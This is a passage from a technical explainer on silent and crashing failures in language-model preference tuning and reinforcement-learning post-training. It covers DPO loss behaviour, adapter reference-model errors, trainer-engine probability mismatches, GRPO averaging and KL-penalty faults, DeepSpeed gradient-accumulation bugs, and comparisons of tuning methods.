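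| Identical answers after truncation | the two gradients cancel | a few pairs after processing |
| Inconsistent labels | different pairs push the model in opposite directions | a random sample of pairs |

Rounding can cancel small weight updates, and it is easy to overlook. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight near 0.02 leaves it unchanged. TRL loads a model in 32-bit precision by default if the user supplies only its name, but a user who loads the model separately can choose another format.

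The learning rate also depends on which weights the developer trains. Hugging Face suggests about 0.00001 for adapters, which are the weights that methods such as LoRA add to a model and train. That is ten times the default for DPO. Users who continue training an existing adapter have to load it as trainable, as in Hugging Face's example.

Adapters can also cause DPO to use the wrong reference model. To save memory, software can keep one copy of the main model and calculate the reference probabilities with the adapter switched off. This works when the adapter is new. But if the developer trained the adapter during SFT and continues training it with DPO, switching it off restores the model from before SFT, so DPO measures changes against that model instead of the SFT model.

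In that case the first loss will usually differ from 0.693, so it is a useful check before a long run. The check is reliable only with dropout off, because dropout randomly disables parts of the network and makes identical models produce different outputs. TRL turns dropout off by default.

Users usually fix a wrong reference model by merging the SFT adapter into the base model before DPO, or by providing the SFT model separately. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, TRL uses the model's state before DPO as the reference if the user doesn't provide one. TRL can also update the reference during training, but doesn't allow this for adapter runs that have no separate reference model.

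### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

A falling DPO loss doesn't mean that the chosen answer has become more likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has changed the log-probability of the chosen answer by −5 and that of the rejected answer by −25, compared with the reference. The loss for this pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (-5 - (-25))\big) = -\log \sigma(2) \approx 0.127$$

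The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, but the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 10 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 10. The probability taken from the two answers has gone to other answers, which may not appear anywhere in the data.

A fall of 5 in an answer's log-probability is less dramatic when the answer is long. Over 200 tokens, it makes each token about 2.5% less likely on average. Developers therefore need to read some of the model's new answers before deciding that a run has failed.

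A user in the GitHub thread *DPO training make model even worse* reported that the loss fell, but the model became much less likely to produce the rejected answers and slightly less likely to produce the chosen ones. The thread also includes results from the project's own example, where the reward for the chosen answer drifted down as the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards grew. A maintainer replied that DPO was "very tricky and finicky" and pointed to a research paper on the subject. The user got an explanation but no confirmed fix. Lambert shows the same drift in a DPO run with the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model.

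The cause lies in how one update affects both answers. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. After a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx c\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

Here $c$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and how badly the model currently ranks the pair. The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen answer. The second comes from lowering the probability of the rejected answer, which also lowers that of the chosen answer if the two gradients point in similar directions. When the second term is larger, the chosen answer's probability falls. This is more likely when the answers share much of their wording. The gap between them still grows, because its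 change is proportional to $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which can't be negative.

Hugging Face says DPO typically works more by making rejected answers less likely than by making chosen ones more likely. TRL logs an "implicit reward" for each answer, which is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. In the example above, the rewards are −0.5 and −2.5. The forum advice in *DPOConfig* is not to treat negative rewards as proof of failure, since they only mean that the model gives the answers less probability than the reference does. But a user who watches only the gap between the rewards, here 2, will not see that both answers have become less likely.

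With a higher $\beta$, the model can reach the same loss while moving less far from the reference model. A loss of 0.127 requires a difference of 20 between the log-ratios when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 4 when it is 0.5. Raising $\beta$ doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely, and a very high value may prevent useful changes.

Recommendations since 2025 include adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers. This term raises the loss when those answers become less likely, so changes of −5 and −25 no longer give the same loss as +10 and −10. TRL supports the combination directly. The advice in *DPOConfig* also mentions an older setting for it, `rpo_alpha`, which is missing from TRL's current list of options, so users who follow a forum answer from 2025 may have to adapt it to the current version.

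An SFT loss is useful only if the chosen answers are worth imitating. In some pairs both answers are wrong, and in others the model can already do better than the chosen one. TRL offers two losses, suited to models of different quality relative to the chosen answers. `apo_zero` raises the likelihood of the chosen answers and suits a model whose own answers are worse. If the model's answers are already better, `apo_down` is more suitable. It intentionally lowers the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected answers, with a stronger effect on the rejected one.

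Lambert recommends that the preference data include some answers from the model being tuned, so that DPO adjusts text the model is likely to produce. He also cites 2025 research on "delta learning", which found that the difference in quality between the answers matters more than which models wrote them. The developers of Olmo 3 used this approach, for example by pairing preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. According to the forum advice, small datasets and pairs that are too similar can produce a growing reward gap but worse text.

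In December 2025, NVIDIA combined DPO for its Nemotron 3 models with a loss that trains the model to classify each answer separately as good or bad. The result therefore no longer depends only on the gap between two answers. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

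## Reported failures when a model trains on its own output

PPO and GRPO train a model on its own output, so a fault in one training step can change the text the model learns from in the next.

The trainer converts the rollouts' scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer is than expected. It then uses the advantages to update the model and copies the new weights back to the generation engine.

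In the formulas given in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, both algorithms average a term like this over the tokens of the answers:

$$\min\big(w_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answer. The ratio $w_t$ starts at 1 and changes if the trainer makes several updates with the same answers. Clipping stops a token from pushing the update further once its ratio has moved too far from 1, for example above 1.2 for a token in a good answer.

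### A practitioner's catalogue

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists dozens of failures that occurred when models trained on their own output. The book is one person's record of training runs on two eight-GPU machines, often using only a few of the GPUs. All the reinforcement-learning runs used verifiable rewards, so they provide no evidence about how reward models fail, but many of the software faults don't depend on where the reward comes from.

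Verma saw some of the failures directly and took others from the libraries' issue trackers. The table below lists six of the main tracker entries. The last column is an inference from how each fault works, because nobody seems to have tested these faults with a reward model.

| Reported failure | Issue cited | Crash or silent | With a learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine writes gibberish after the first weight copy | vLLM 15254, 16564 | Silent, but obvious in the answers | Same fault, and the reward model scores the gibberish |
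| Engine keeps old weights after waking | TRL 5312 | Silent | Same |
| Loss includes padding | verl 3805 | Silent | Same, mainly in multi-turn tasks |
| Loss average depends on answer length | TRL 2995 | Silent | Same |
| Main memory fills up after about 100 steps | verl 4995 | Crash | Same |
| Sleep mode works for only one engine per process | verl 1193 | Not stated | More likely to matter if the reward model needs its own engine |

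Verma warns that the issue numbers may have changed. The numbers in the table are useful leads, but they don't show whether the maintainers agreed with each diagnosis. The explanations for the padding and averaging faults can be checked against other evidence.

### When the engine and the trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the engine and the trainer can disagree about a token's probability, which affects the update. For one token, the disagreement is the ratio

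$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{engine}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

which should equal 1. Small differences can add up over a long answer. If the trainer's probability were 1% lower for every one of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel.

Numerical precision is one cause. In January 2025, while testing vLLM with TRL, the developer qgallouedec found that results were significantly worse when vLLM used the 16-bit format bfloat16, according to a comment in Hugging Face's *trl metrics*, a dataset of posts from TRL's tracker. The developer suspected that bfloat16 made generation noisier but hadn't confirmed it, and set vLLM to 32-bit precision. The run was still 2.2 times as fast as one without vLLM.

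Storing weights in the same format in the trainer and the generator may not be enough to prevent a precision mismatch. *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* distinguishes the precision used to store weights from the precision used for matrix multiplications. A trainer can store weights in 32 bits but multiply them in 16.

Compressing the engine's weights can cause a much larger mismatch. When Verma used a 4-bit version of a model to write the answers, 18.6% of the token ratios fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, beyond which the trainer clips them. The compressed engine was also about 5% slower in that test.

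For comparison, the trainer clipped only about 0.1% to 0.35% of tokens when Dong, Fu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, 2026). Each step used 128 maths problems, with 16 answers to each, and made four updates. The mismatch, measured as the standard deviation of $\rho_t$, kept growing even though verl copied the weights to the engine every step.

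They argue that the mismatch changes how much each token counts in the update. This slightly alters the training goal, and the model can drift towards parameters for which the two programs disagree even more. Correcting the token weights slowed the growth but did not stop it. Stricter clipping of individual tokens was associated with faster growth, although developers use clipping to keep training stable.

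TRL added such a correction in a pull request by LeonEricsson (2025), in *[GRPO] Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch*, merged in September 2025. It multiplies the update by the ratio $\rho$, capped so that a few tokens can't dominate. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives 2 as an example cap and describes a stricter version that discards anything outside a range such as 0.5 to 2. verl also offers both approaches, according to its *Rollout Correction*.

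Users can apply the correction to each token or to the whole answer. According to Hugging Face, correcting each token gives steadier updates but a biased gradient, while correcting the whole answer avoids the bias. But the whole-answer ratio is the product of all the token ratios, so on a long answer it can become so small that the answer hardly affects training.

The correction also needs accurate probabilities from the engine. LeonEricsson noted that vLLM sometimes returned "NaN" for a token it had chosen, and that older versions couldn't return the probabilities actually used for sampling. A NaN spreads through every later calculation and shows up in the log, but an ordinary mismatch produces no visible error.

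A run with a learned reward model would have the same problem, because $\rho_t$ doesn't involve the reward. Chat answers are usually shorter than mathematical reasoning, so the differences accumulate over fewer tokens. The evidence that the mismatch grows comes from runs with verifiable rewards on one model, so it may not apply to a typical RLHF run.

Inconsistent formatting can have a similar effect. Verma lists a chat template for the QwQ-32B model that formats multi-turn conversations differently during generation and training. The trainer then calculates the probability of an answer given a slightly different prompt from the one the model saw when generating it. This mismatch also raises no error, and it can occur with any type of reward.

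### Missing and combined rewards

If a reward function returns nothing, the trainer may silently record a score of zero, according to Verma. With a verifiable reward, zero normally means that the answer is wrong, so only correct answers would lose reward because of this error.

Only the differences between a learned reward model's scores matter, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. Suppose three answers score −4, −3 and −2, and the score for a fourth is missing. If the software records the missing score as zero, the fourth answer gets the highest score in the group, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. A reward model running inside the trainer will normally return a number, so the risk is greater when the score comes from a separate server that can time out, or from a language model whose verdict a program has to extract from text. Verma advises developers to stop the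 run if a score is missing.

Adding several rewards together can cause a different silent failure, in which the component that varies most dominates the total. If a reward model's scores range from −5 to 5 and a format check gives 0 or 1, the format check has little influence on which answer scores highest.

The sources disagree about the remedy. Hugging Face describes a method that puts rewards on the same scale before adding them, and reports that the method's inventors found it preserved more of the training signal. Verma tried four versions of a similar idea on a search task, and none beat the existing setup, apparently because the extra rewards diluted the signal for correct answers. Verma instead gives credit for the other rewards only when the answer is correct. This is harder to apply to open-ended chat, where no program can tell whether an answer is correct.

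### Groups in which every answer scores the same

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage from the scores of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers and $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Training doesn't crash, but the model learns nothing from that prompt about which answers are better. Verma recommends tracking the share of groups in which every answer has the same score.

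Sometimes the cause is in the engine. Verma also reports a case in which the software silently set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero when it requested one answer at a time. The model would then write the same answer to a prompt every time, and even a reward model would score every copy the same.

A learned reward model rarely gives different answers exactly the same score, but the formula can exaggerate small differences between scores. Because it divides by the spread, scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 give almost exactly the same advantages as scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Differences that are probably just noise in the reward model can therefore have as much influence as large differences in quality. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that the division may bias training according to the difficulty of the question, and the library lets users turn it off. PPO doesn't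 compare answers in groups, so it has neither problem.

Verma also describes runs in which groups without variation ended in 256 tokens of garbage. Verma attributes this to the model minimising the only remaining term, the penalty for leaving the reference model, by repeating one string. This seems doubtful, because the penalty is lowest when the model matches the reference model, so on its own it should pull the model back towards normal text.

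In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user worried about a logged loss of 0.0. A reply pointed out that the gradient was consistently above zero, at roughly 0.06 to 0.12, so the model was changing.

In TRL issue 2565, qgallouedec explains why. At the first update after generation, every $w_t$ is 1, and the advantages in a group add up to zero. The logged loss therefore contains only the penalty, which is zero if the user has switched it off. The gradient can still be large because it raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others. This is true for either kind of reward source, so the rewards and the gradient are more useful to watch than the loss.

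### Averages that favour certain lengths

The advantages cancel exactly only if each answer has the same weight in the average. TRL issue 2995, as Verma reports it, concerned a loss that wasn't zero even with the penalty switched off. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, while another has 300 tokens and an advantage of −1. If the software averages within each answer first, the result is

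$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$$

If it averages over all 400 tokens at once, the result is

$$\frac{100 - 300}{400} = -0.5$$

Training minimises the negative of this average, so the logged loss is then 0.5. It is non-zero only because of the averaging method.

Verma calls the average over all tokens biased because longer answers have more influence. But averaging within each answer also has a length effect. A token in a 100-token wrong answer is penalized three times as much as one in a 300-token wrong answer, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. A GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO removes this effect by dividing by a constant. Verma says Dr. GRPO solves the problem, but elsewhere recommends averaging within each answer as the first remedy when answers keep getting longer.

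These effects produce no error message and work the same way with any reward. They may be harder to detect in RLHF, because a reward model that prefers long answers can also make answers longer. The choice of average and the reward are separate settings, so developers can change one while keeping the other fixed.

Padding can distort the average further. According to Verma, verl issue 3805 describes a mask that counts everything up to the length limit if the answer has no end token. A published copy of verl's source code is consistent with this. The function that builds the mask takes the answer and the end token but not the padding token, so it has no direct way to detect padding.

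In ordinary chat training, an answer without an end token has usually reached the length limit, so no padding follows it. The fault matters more in multi-turn tasks, where a conversation can stop because it has used all its turns. Verma considers it the most dangerous of the verl faults because it can silently affect every statistic in the run.

### Errors in the penalty for drifting

Calculating the exact divergence from the reference model would require every possible answer, so the software estimates it from the tokens in the rollouts. The simplest estimate for one token is

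$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This is negative whenever the trained model gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does. Individual negative values are normal, but the average should be positive over enough tokens.

A persistently negative average suggests that the tokens came from a different model or different sampling settings. Suppose the reference model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the trained model gives them 60% and 40%. Then $k_1$ is about 0.182 for the first token and −0.223 for the second. If the trained model chooses the tokens, the average is 0.020. If the weight copy has failed and the engine still has the original weights, it chooses each token half the time and the average is −0.020.

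The fault doesn't stop the run. If the software subtracts the penalty from the reward, a negative penalty increases the reward. This can happen with either kind of reward, but developers who use verifiable rewards often leave out the penalty.

GRPO's original formula uses another estimate, $k_3 = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. This estimate is never negative, which makes it less noisy but also means it can't produce the negative values that were the warning sign in the example above.

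On average, the gradient of $k_3$ is the gradient of the divergence from the reference model to the trained model, but the intended penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction. Both divergences are zero when the models agree, but they penalize disagreements differently. BestHub's *Why the Common KL Penalty in LLM RL Training Is Biased* says that verl and OpenRLHF put $k_3$ directly in the loss by default, and reports that researchers at Mila found this made training less stable. Their remedy, which Verma also recommends, is to subtract $k_1$ from the reward instead.

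DeepSeek's developers used a different remedy for DeepSeek-V3.2, multiplying $k_3$ by $w_t$. According to Hugging Face, TRL now does this by default whenever the penalty is enabled.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a fault in TRL's version of this correction and links it to pull request 6594. TRL can calculate one ratio per token or, as the GRPO variant GSPO does, one for the whole answer. According to Bajaj, when users chose the single ratio, TRL also applied it to the penalty, where the correction needs a ratio for each token.

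The formulas show how such a fault could go unnoticed. At the first update after generation, every ratio is 1, so the loss is identical in the correct and faulty versions. But the software also differentiates the ratio, which adds these terms to the gradient:

$$\text{correct: } \sum_t k_{3,t}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \text{faulty: } \bar{k}_3\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

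In the faulty version, every token gets $\bar{k}_3$, the average over the answer, instead of its own value. This part of the penalty is therefore too weak for tokens that have drifted far and too strong for those that haven't.

Bajaj's account conflicts with Hugging Face's documentation on some details. Bajaj defines the ratio as the current model's probability divided by the reference model's, but the documentation uses the probability from the model that wrote the answer as the divisor. Bajaj also describes the single ratio as an ordinary average of the token ratios, while the documentation uses their geometric mean.

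Bajaj also overstates how many runs could have been affected. The paper says any GRPO run using the single ratio would have had corrupted gradients, but the fault doesn't affect runs without the penalty, and Hugging Face's recommended GSPO settings turn the penalty off. The fault can't be older than the DeepSeek correction feature, which a January 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *Releases* already listed. Bajaj says the training curves looked normal but doesn't show any from an affected run.

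The claim that TRL used the wrong ratio in one combination of settings is plausible, but there is no good evidence of how much harm this did. RLHF runs that used the single ratio would be more exposed than runs with verifiable rewards, because RLHF runs usually keep the penalty.

### Copying the weights back

How the trainer passes the new weights to the engine depends on where the engine runs. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* distinguishes setups in which the trainer and engine share GPUs from those in which each has its own. On shared GPUs, the two programs take turns and the weights hardly have to move. On separate GPUs, the trainer has to send the weights across, but the engine can keep generating text while the trainer works.

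vLLM has a "sleep" mode that frees GPU memory for programs that take turns with it. The first level keeps a copy of the model's weights in CPU memory, and the second discards them. In a TRL pull request, xxrjun (2025) argued that the second level should suit GRPO because the trainer replaces the weights after every step. This saves memory, but leaves the engine without valid weights unless the trainer's new weights are copied in successfully.

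Verma's catalogue lists two ways that copying new weights to vLLM can fail. In one, vLLM outputs gibberish after the first copy because it loads the new weights while the old ones still occupy memory. The suggested fix is to use sleep level 1 or a vLLM version with a corrected loader. In the other, TRL wakes vLLM without loading the new weights, and the reward never improves.

The flat reward curve in the second case is misleading because the engine keeps generating answers with old weights, so the curve measures the old model's performance. The trainer keeps updating its own model, which may have become better or much worse. Testing that model outside the engine would reveal the difference. Developers can also compare the probabilities that the engine and trainer assign to a few answers just after each transfer of weights.

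Some sleep failures do stop the run. In verl, the engine normally wakes when it receives new weights, but PPO users can train the value function alone for the first few steps, so there are no new weights to send. lwzhenglittle (2026), in *wake up rollout replicas when actor update is skipped by critic warmup*, reported that the engine then stayed asleep and the next request caused an error. This fault affects only PPO, with either kind of reward.

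*What situations could cause the 'Memory usage increased after sleeping' problem?* describes another user's verl run that stopped with this error. vLLM had checked whether sleeping freed memory and found that usage had gone up. The error was unrelated to the reward. The reply attributed it to differences in how the user's hardware, an Ascend processor, manages memory.

vLLM (2026) acknowledged in May that each training library had been writing its own code for copying weights, and introduced a standard interface. The same release fixed deadlocks in some large asynchronous setups, where the engine keeps writing while the trainer updates the model. In these setups, some answers come from slightly old weights by design. Developers therefore need to check how old the weights are, since a small delay is normal.

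### Running out of memory

Memory failures crash the run, sometimes only after hours of normal training. Verma reports that in verl issue 4995, records of rewards and answers piled up in CPU memory until the system killed the worker processes after about 100 steps. Someone watching only GPU memory would miss the cause. Verma also describes a leak in PyTorch 2.6 that filled GPU memory between steps 200 and 500, and recommends upgrading to version 2.7.

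Other runs take up too much memory from the start. Verma lists a run that failed when vLLM could reserve 80% of GPU memory, because the reservation didn't account for the trainer's changing needs. The run worked at 60%. In another entry, a model took more memory than the user expected because vLLM loaded it in 16-bit precision instead of the requested 4-bit.

OpenRLHF's *Hybrid Engine* says that when vLLM and the model share GPUs, their combined share of memory should be less than 100%. On eight 80 GB GPUs, it suggests giving vLLM 60% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 40% for a 34-billion-parameter model. For models with 70 billion parameters or more, it recommends separate GPUs. A learned reward model and PPO's value model each take up additional memory, so settings that work for GRPO with a checking program may crash an RLHF run.

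## Experiments that repair or inject faults

Bug reports can show that a fault exists, but rarely how much it harmed a model. To measure the harm, researchers have to train the same model with and without the fault. Some have repaired real bugs and compared the results, and others have deliberately added faults to working setups. Most of these experiments use SFT or verifiable rewards, so their results apply to preference tuning mainly where it uses the same software.

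### What two real bugs cost

Limozin and colleagues examined methods that combine SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in a single stage. The methods' developers had reported better results than from the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But some had trained their SFT models with OpenRLHF or LLaMA-Factory, or copied scores from others who did. Both libraries were exposed to the DeepSpeed optimizer bug and the loss-averaging bug, which weakened SFT.

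A misplaced line of code caused the optimizer bug. DeepSpeed numbers the micro-batches of each update, starting from zero. The GPU added up their gradients correctly, but the line that copied gradients to the optimizer in CPU memory was in a branch that ran only for micro-batch zero. The fix moved that line out of the branch.

The fault could waste most of the data. In the repair experiment, each update covered 64 examples on four GPUs, or 16 per GPU. If every micro-batch held one example, the faulty optimizer would have used only four of the 64. The updates probably became noisier but not much smaller, because the Adam optimizer scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients.

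The second bug was in the averaging of the loss. SFT code should average over all the answer tokens in a batch, but the faulty code averaged within each micro-batch and then took the mean of those averages. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 answer tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0:

$$\text{faulty: } \frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} = 1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{correct: } \frac{10 \times 2.0 + 90 \times 1.0}{100} = 1.10$$

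Each of the 100 tokens should have 1% of the weight. With the bug, a token in the small micro-batch has 5% and a token in the large one has about 0.56%, a ninefold difference. The same distortion occurs when each GPU averages its own tokens and the software then averages those results across GPUs.

Correct code may instead give every answer equal weight, as a user did in the forum thread *[Trainer] Evaluation loss changes with batch size*. The bug makes a token's weight depend on which other answers are in its micro-batch.

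The repair first counts the tokens on all GPUs. Each GPU divides its summed loss by that total, then multiplies by the number of GPUs to offset the averaging that follows. If the two micro-batches in the example were on separate GPUs, the results would be 0.4 and 1.8, which average to the correct 1.10.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 worked solutions, three times with each version of the software. They averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark:

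| Software | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF as shipped | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl, for comparison | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer bug accounts for most of the 5.7 points. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, fixing both bugs raised the score from 25.8 to 34.9. The averaging bug lowered scores by less than a point, about as much as they varied between runs of the faulty version, so its effect on the final model is uncertain.

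The averaging bug made the logged loss jump around, while the optimizer bug shifted the average loss and made the logged gradients much too small. The researchers could recognize these signs only because they had correct runs to compare with. A user with a single run wouldn't know what size of gradient to expect.

A user couldn't have identified the cause from the final score either. When Limozin and colleagues trained with another team's settings, which included a tenfold lower learning rate and twice the batch size, the average was also 48.3. A user who saw that score could reasonably have spent weeks adjusting settings when the actual cause was a bug in DeepSpeed.

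### How the optimizer bug got in

The optimizer bug came from a September 2024 change to DeepSpeed that corrected how it numbered micro-batches during gradient accumulation. According to *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, the earlier numbering was inconsistent. With four micro-batches per update, DeepSpeed counted 1, 2, 3, 4 for the first update and 0, 1, 2, 3 afterwards, and it copied gradients at the wrong times.

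DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the eventual repair, links to a comment on the original change that had already pointed out the problem. The fault nevertheless remained until 2026, when Limozin and colleagues submitted their fix. For about a year and a half, a count of bug reports or a sample of merged fixes would have missed this correct public diagnosis.

Developers then found related faults. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* corrects one in which the software kept only the last set of gradients when a run calculated them several times before an update with the accumulation setting at 1. The developer showed the error on two GPUs with a three-layer network. With four gradient calculations per update, some parameters differed from the correct values by 0.002, about twice the learning rate. After the fix, the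 largest difference was less than a hundred-millionth. The change also added a regression test for the original bug.

DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* repaired another fault, which left the last micro-batch out of the averaging across GPUs. By its formula, a run with eight GPUs and four micro-batches per update would misplace about 22% of the gradient. In August 2026, DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* repaired another accumulation error. These repairs suggest that gradient accumulation is easy to get wrong and that ordinary use doesn't expose the errors, but they don't show how many users each fault affected.

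### Published comparisons that reversed

With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 53.2 for the best published score from a blended method. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7 and the best blended method scored 21.5. The blended methods' developers had reported the opposite ranking.

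More training doesn't explain the result. Limozin and colleagues cut the reinforcement-learning stage from 500 steps to 50 and still averaged 55.6 with the Qwen model. By their estimate, this took little more than half the computation of LUFFY, one of the blended methods.

But the bugs explain only part of the reversal. SRFT, the blended method that scored 53.2, had a weak SFT baseline because of its training settings, not the two bugs. SRFT also remained ahead on tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 against 59.9. For Llama, three of the five competing scores came from papers that used a simpler prompt template, so the 22.2-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

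That template may have been a consequence of bad training. Earlier researchers had simplified it because Llama couldn't follow the full instructions, but after correct SFT the model followed them without trouble. If the bugs caused the earlier failures, the researchers had mistaken a software fault for a limitation of the model and designed their experiments around it.

### Which preference-tuning runs the bugs could reach

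All the scores in the repair table come from SFT. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with DPO or a reward model, but the code shows which runs the optimizer bug could have affected. DeepSpeed offers three levels of memory saving, called ZeRO stages. Stage 1 splits the optimizer's data across GPUs, stage 2 also splits the gradients, and stage 3 also splits the model's parameters. A run was exposed if it met all these conditions:

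- It used a DeepSpeed version released with the September 2024 change and without the 2026 repair.
- It used ZeRO stage 1 or 2.
- It kept the optimizer in CPU memory.
- It added up gradients from more than one micro-batch before each update.

Users of TRL can check most of this in their configuration, since Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes settings for both the ZeRO stage and the number of accumulation steps. The type of loss doesn't matter:

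| Run | Effect of the optimizer bug |
|---|---|
| DPO in TRL, OpenRLHF or LLaMA-Factory with all the conditions | direct: the model learns only from the first micro-batch of pairs |
| Reward-model training in OpenRLHF with all the conditions | direct: the reward model learns from fewer comparisons |
| PPO in OpenRLHF with all the conditions | direct for the language model and the value model; the reference and reward models don't change during PPO |
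| Any method with ZeRO stage 3, or with the optimizer on the GPU | none |
| Any method in verl | none |
| Any method that starts from an SFT model trained under the conditions | indirect: training starts from a weaker model |

Memory limits give DPO users a particular reason to choose risky settings. Each pair contains two answers, and the reference model may also take up memory, so a large model may fit only with small micro-batches and an optimizer in CPU memory. LoRA users are less likely to need these settings because they train far fewer weights.

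In an exposed DPO run with 16 micro-batches of one pair each, 15 of every 16 pairs would contribute nothing to the update. The software would still calculate the loss on all 16, so the logged loss could start at 0.693 and fall as usual, but more slowly or less far.

Some experimental evidence suggests that faults in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can carry over into later training. Limozin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning started with higher rewards and reached a better final score after correct SFT than after faulty SFT. Their second stage used verifiable rewards, but preference tuning would presumably suffer in a similar way, and DPO normally also uses the weakened SFT model as its reference.

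The averaging bug affects preference tuning less because DPO and reward-model training calculate one loss per pair. If every micro-batch has the same number of pairs, the mean of the micro-batch means equals the overall mean. A DPO run that adds an SFT loss averaged over tokens could still have the bug in the SFT loss.

PPO and GRPO are vulnerable to loss-averaging errors when they average over tokens, whatever the source of the reward. SkyRL (2026), another reinforcement-learning library, changed its loss averaging in March 2026 to fix such an error. Such errors are separate from GRPO's length bias, which can occur even when the code implements the formula correctly.

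### Comparing methods on the same software

If bugs can reverse a ranking, some of the reported differences between preference-tuning methods may also come from software. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested this by implementing 51 methods in one framework, with the same data handling, optimizer and evaluation code, and comparing a selection of them in about 240 training runs. The preference pairs came from Qwen 2.5 models' own attempts at grade-school maths problems, so the experiment tests preference tuning itself, but without human preferences.

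One set of experiments compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using five runs for each. No variant was significantly better than DPO. ORPO scored highest, averaging 53.9% on the GSM8K maths benchmark against 49.8% for DPO. SimPO, which uses no reference model and averages the log-probability over an answer's tokens, was significantly worse at 38.2%.

Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO, which is reasonable advice. Li also concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about one percentage point, but the runs don't establish this. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, a variant whose scores varied as much as DPO's would need to lead by about six points to count as significantly better. Li says the runs could detect a one-point difference, yet ORPO's lead of more than four points was not significant.

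The second set of runs compared a few methods at several model sizes. These are the GSM8K scores at two of them:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO and SFT swapped places in the ranking, with SimPO moving from last to first. Li attributes this to model size. To check whether LoRA was responsible, Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without it and found little difference.

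Much of the reversal seems to come from answer formatting. The benchmark's strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form, while its flexible scoring looks for the number elsewhere. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 4.9 points higher under strict scoring than under flexible scoring, while SFT scored 3.9 points lower. Under flexible scoring, SimPO would have about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%, which reduces the gap from more than nine points to about 0.6.

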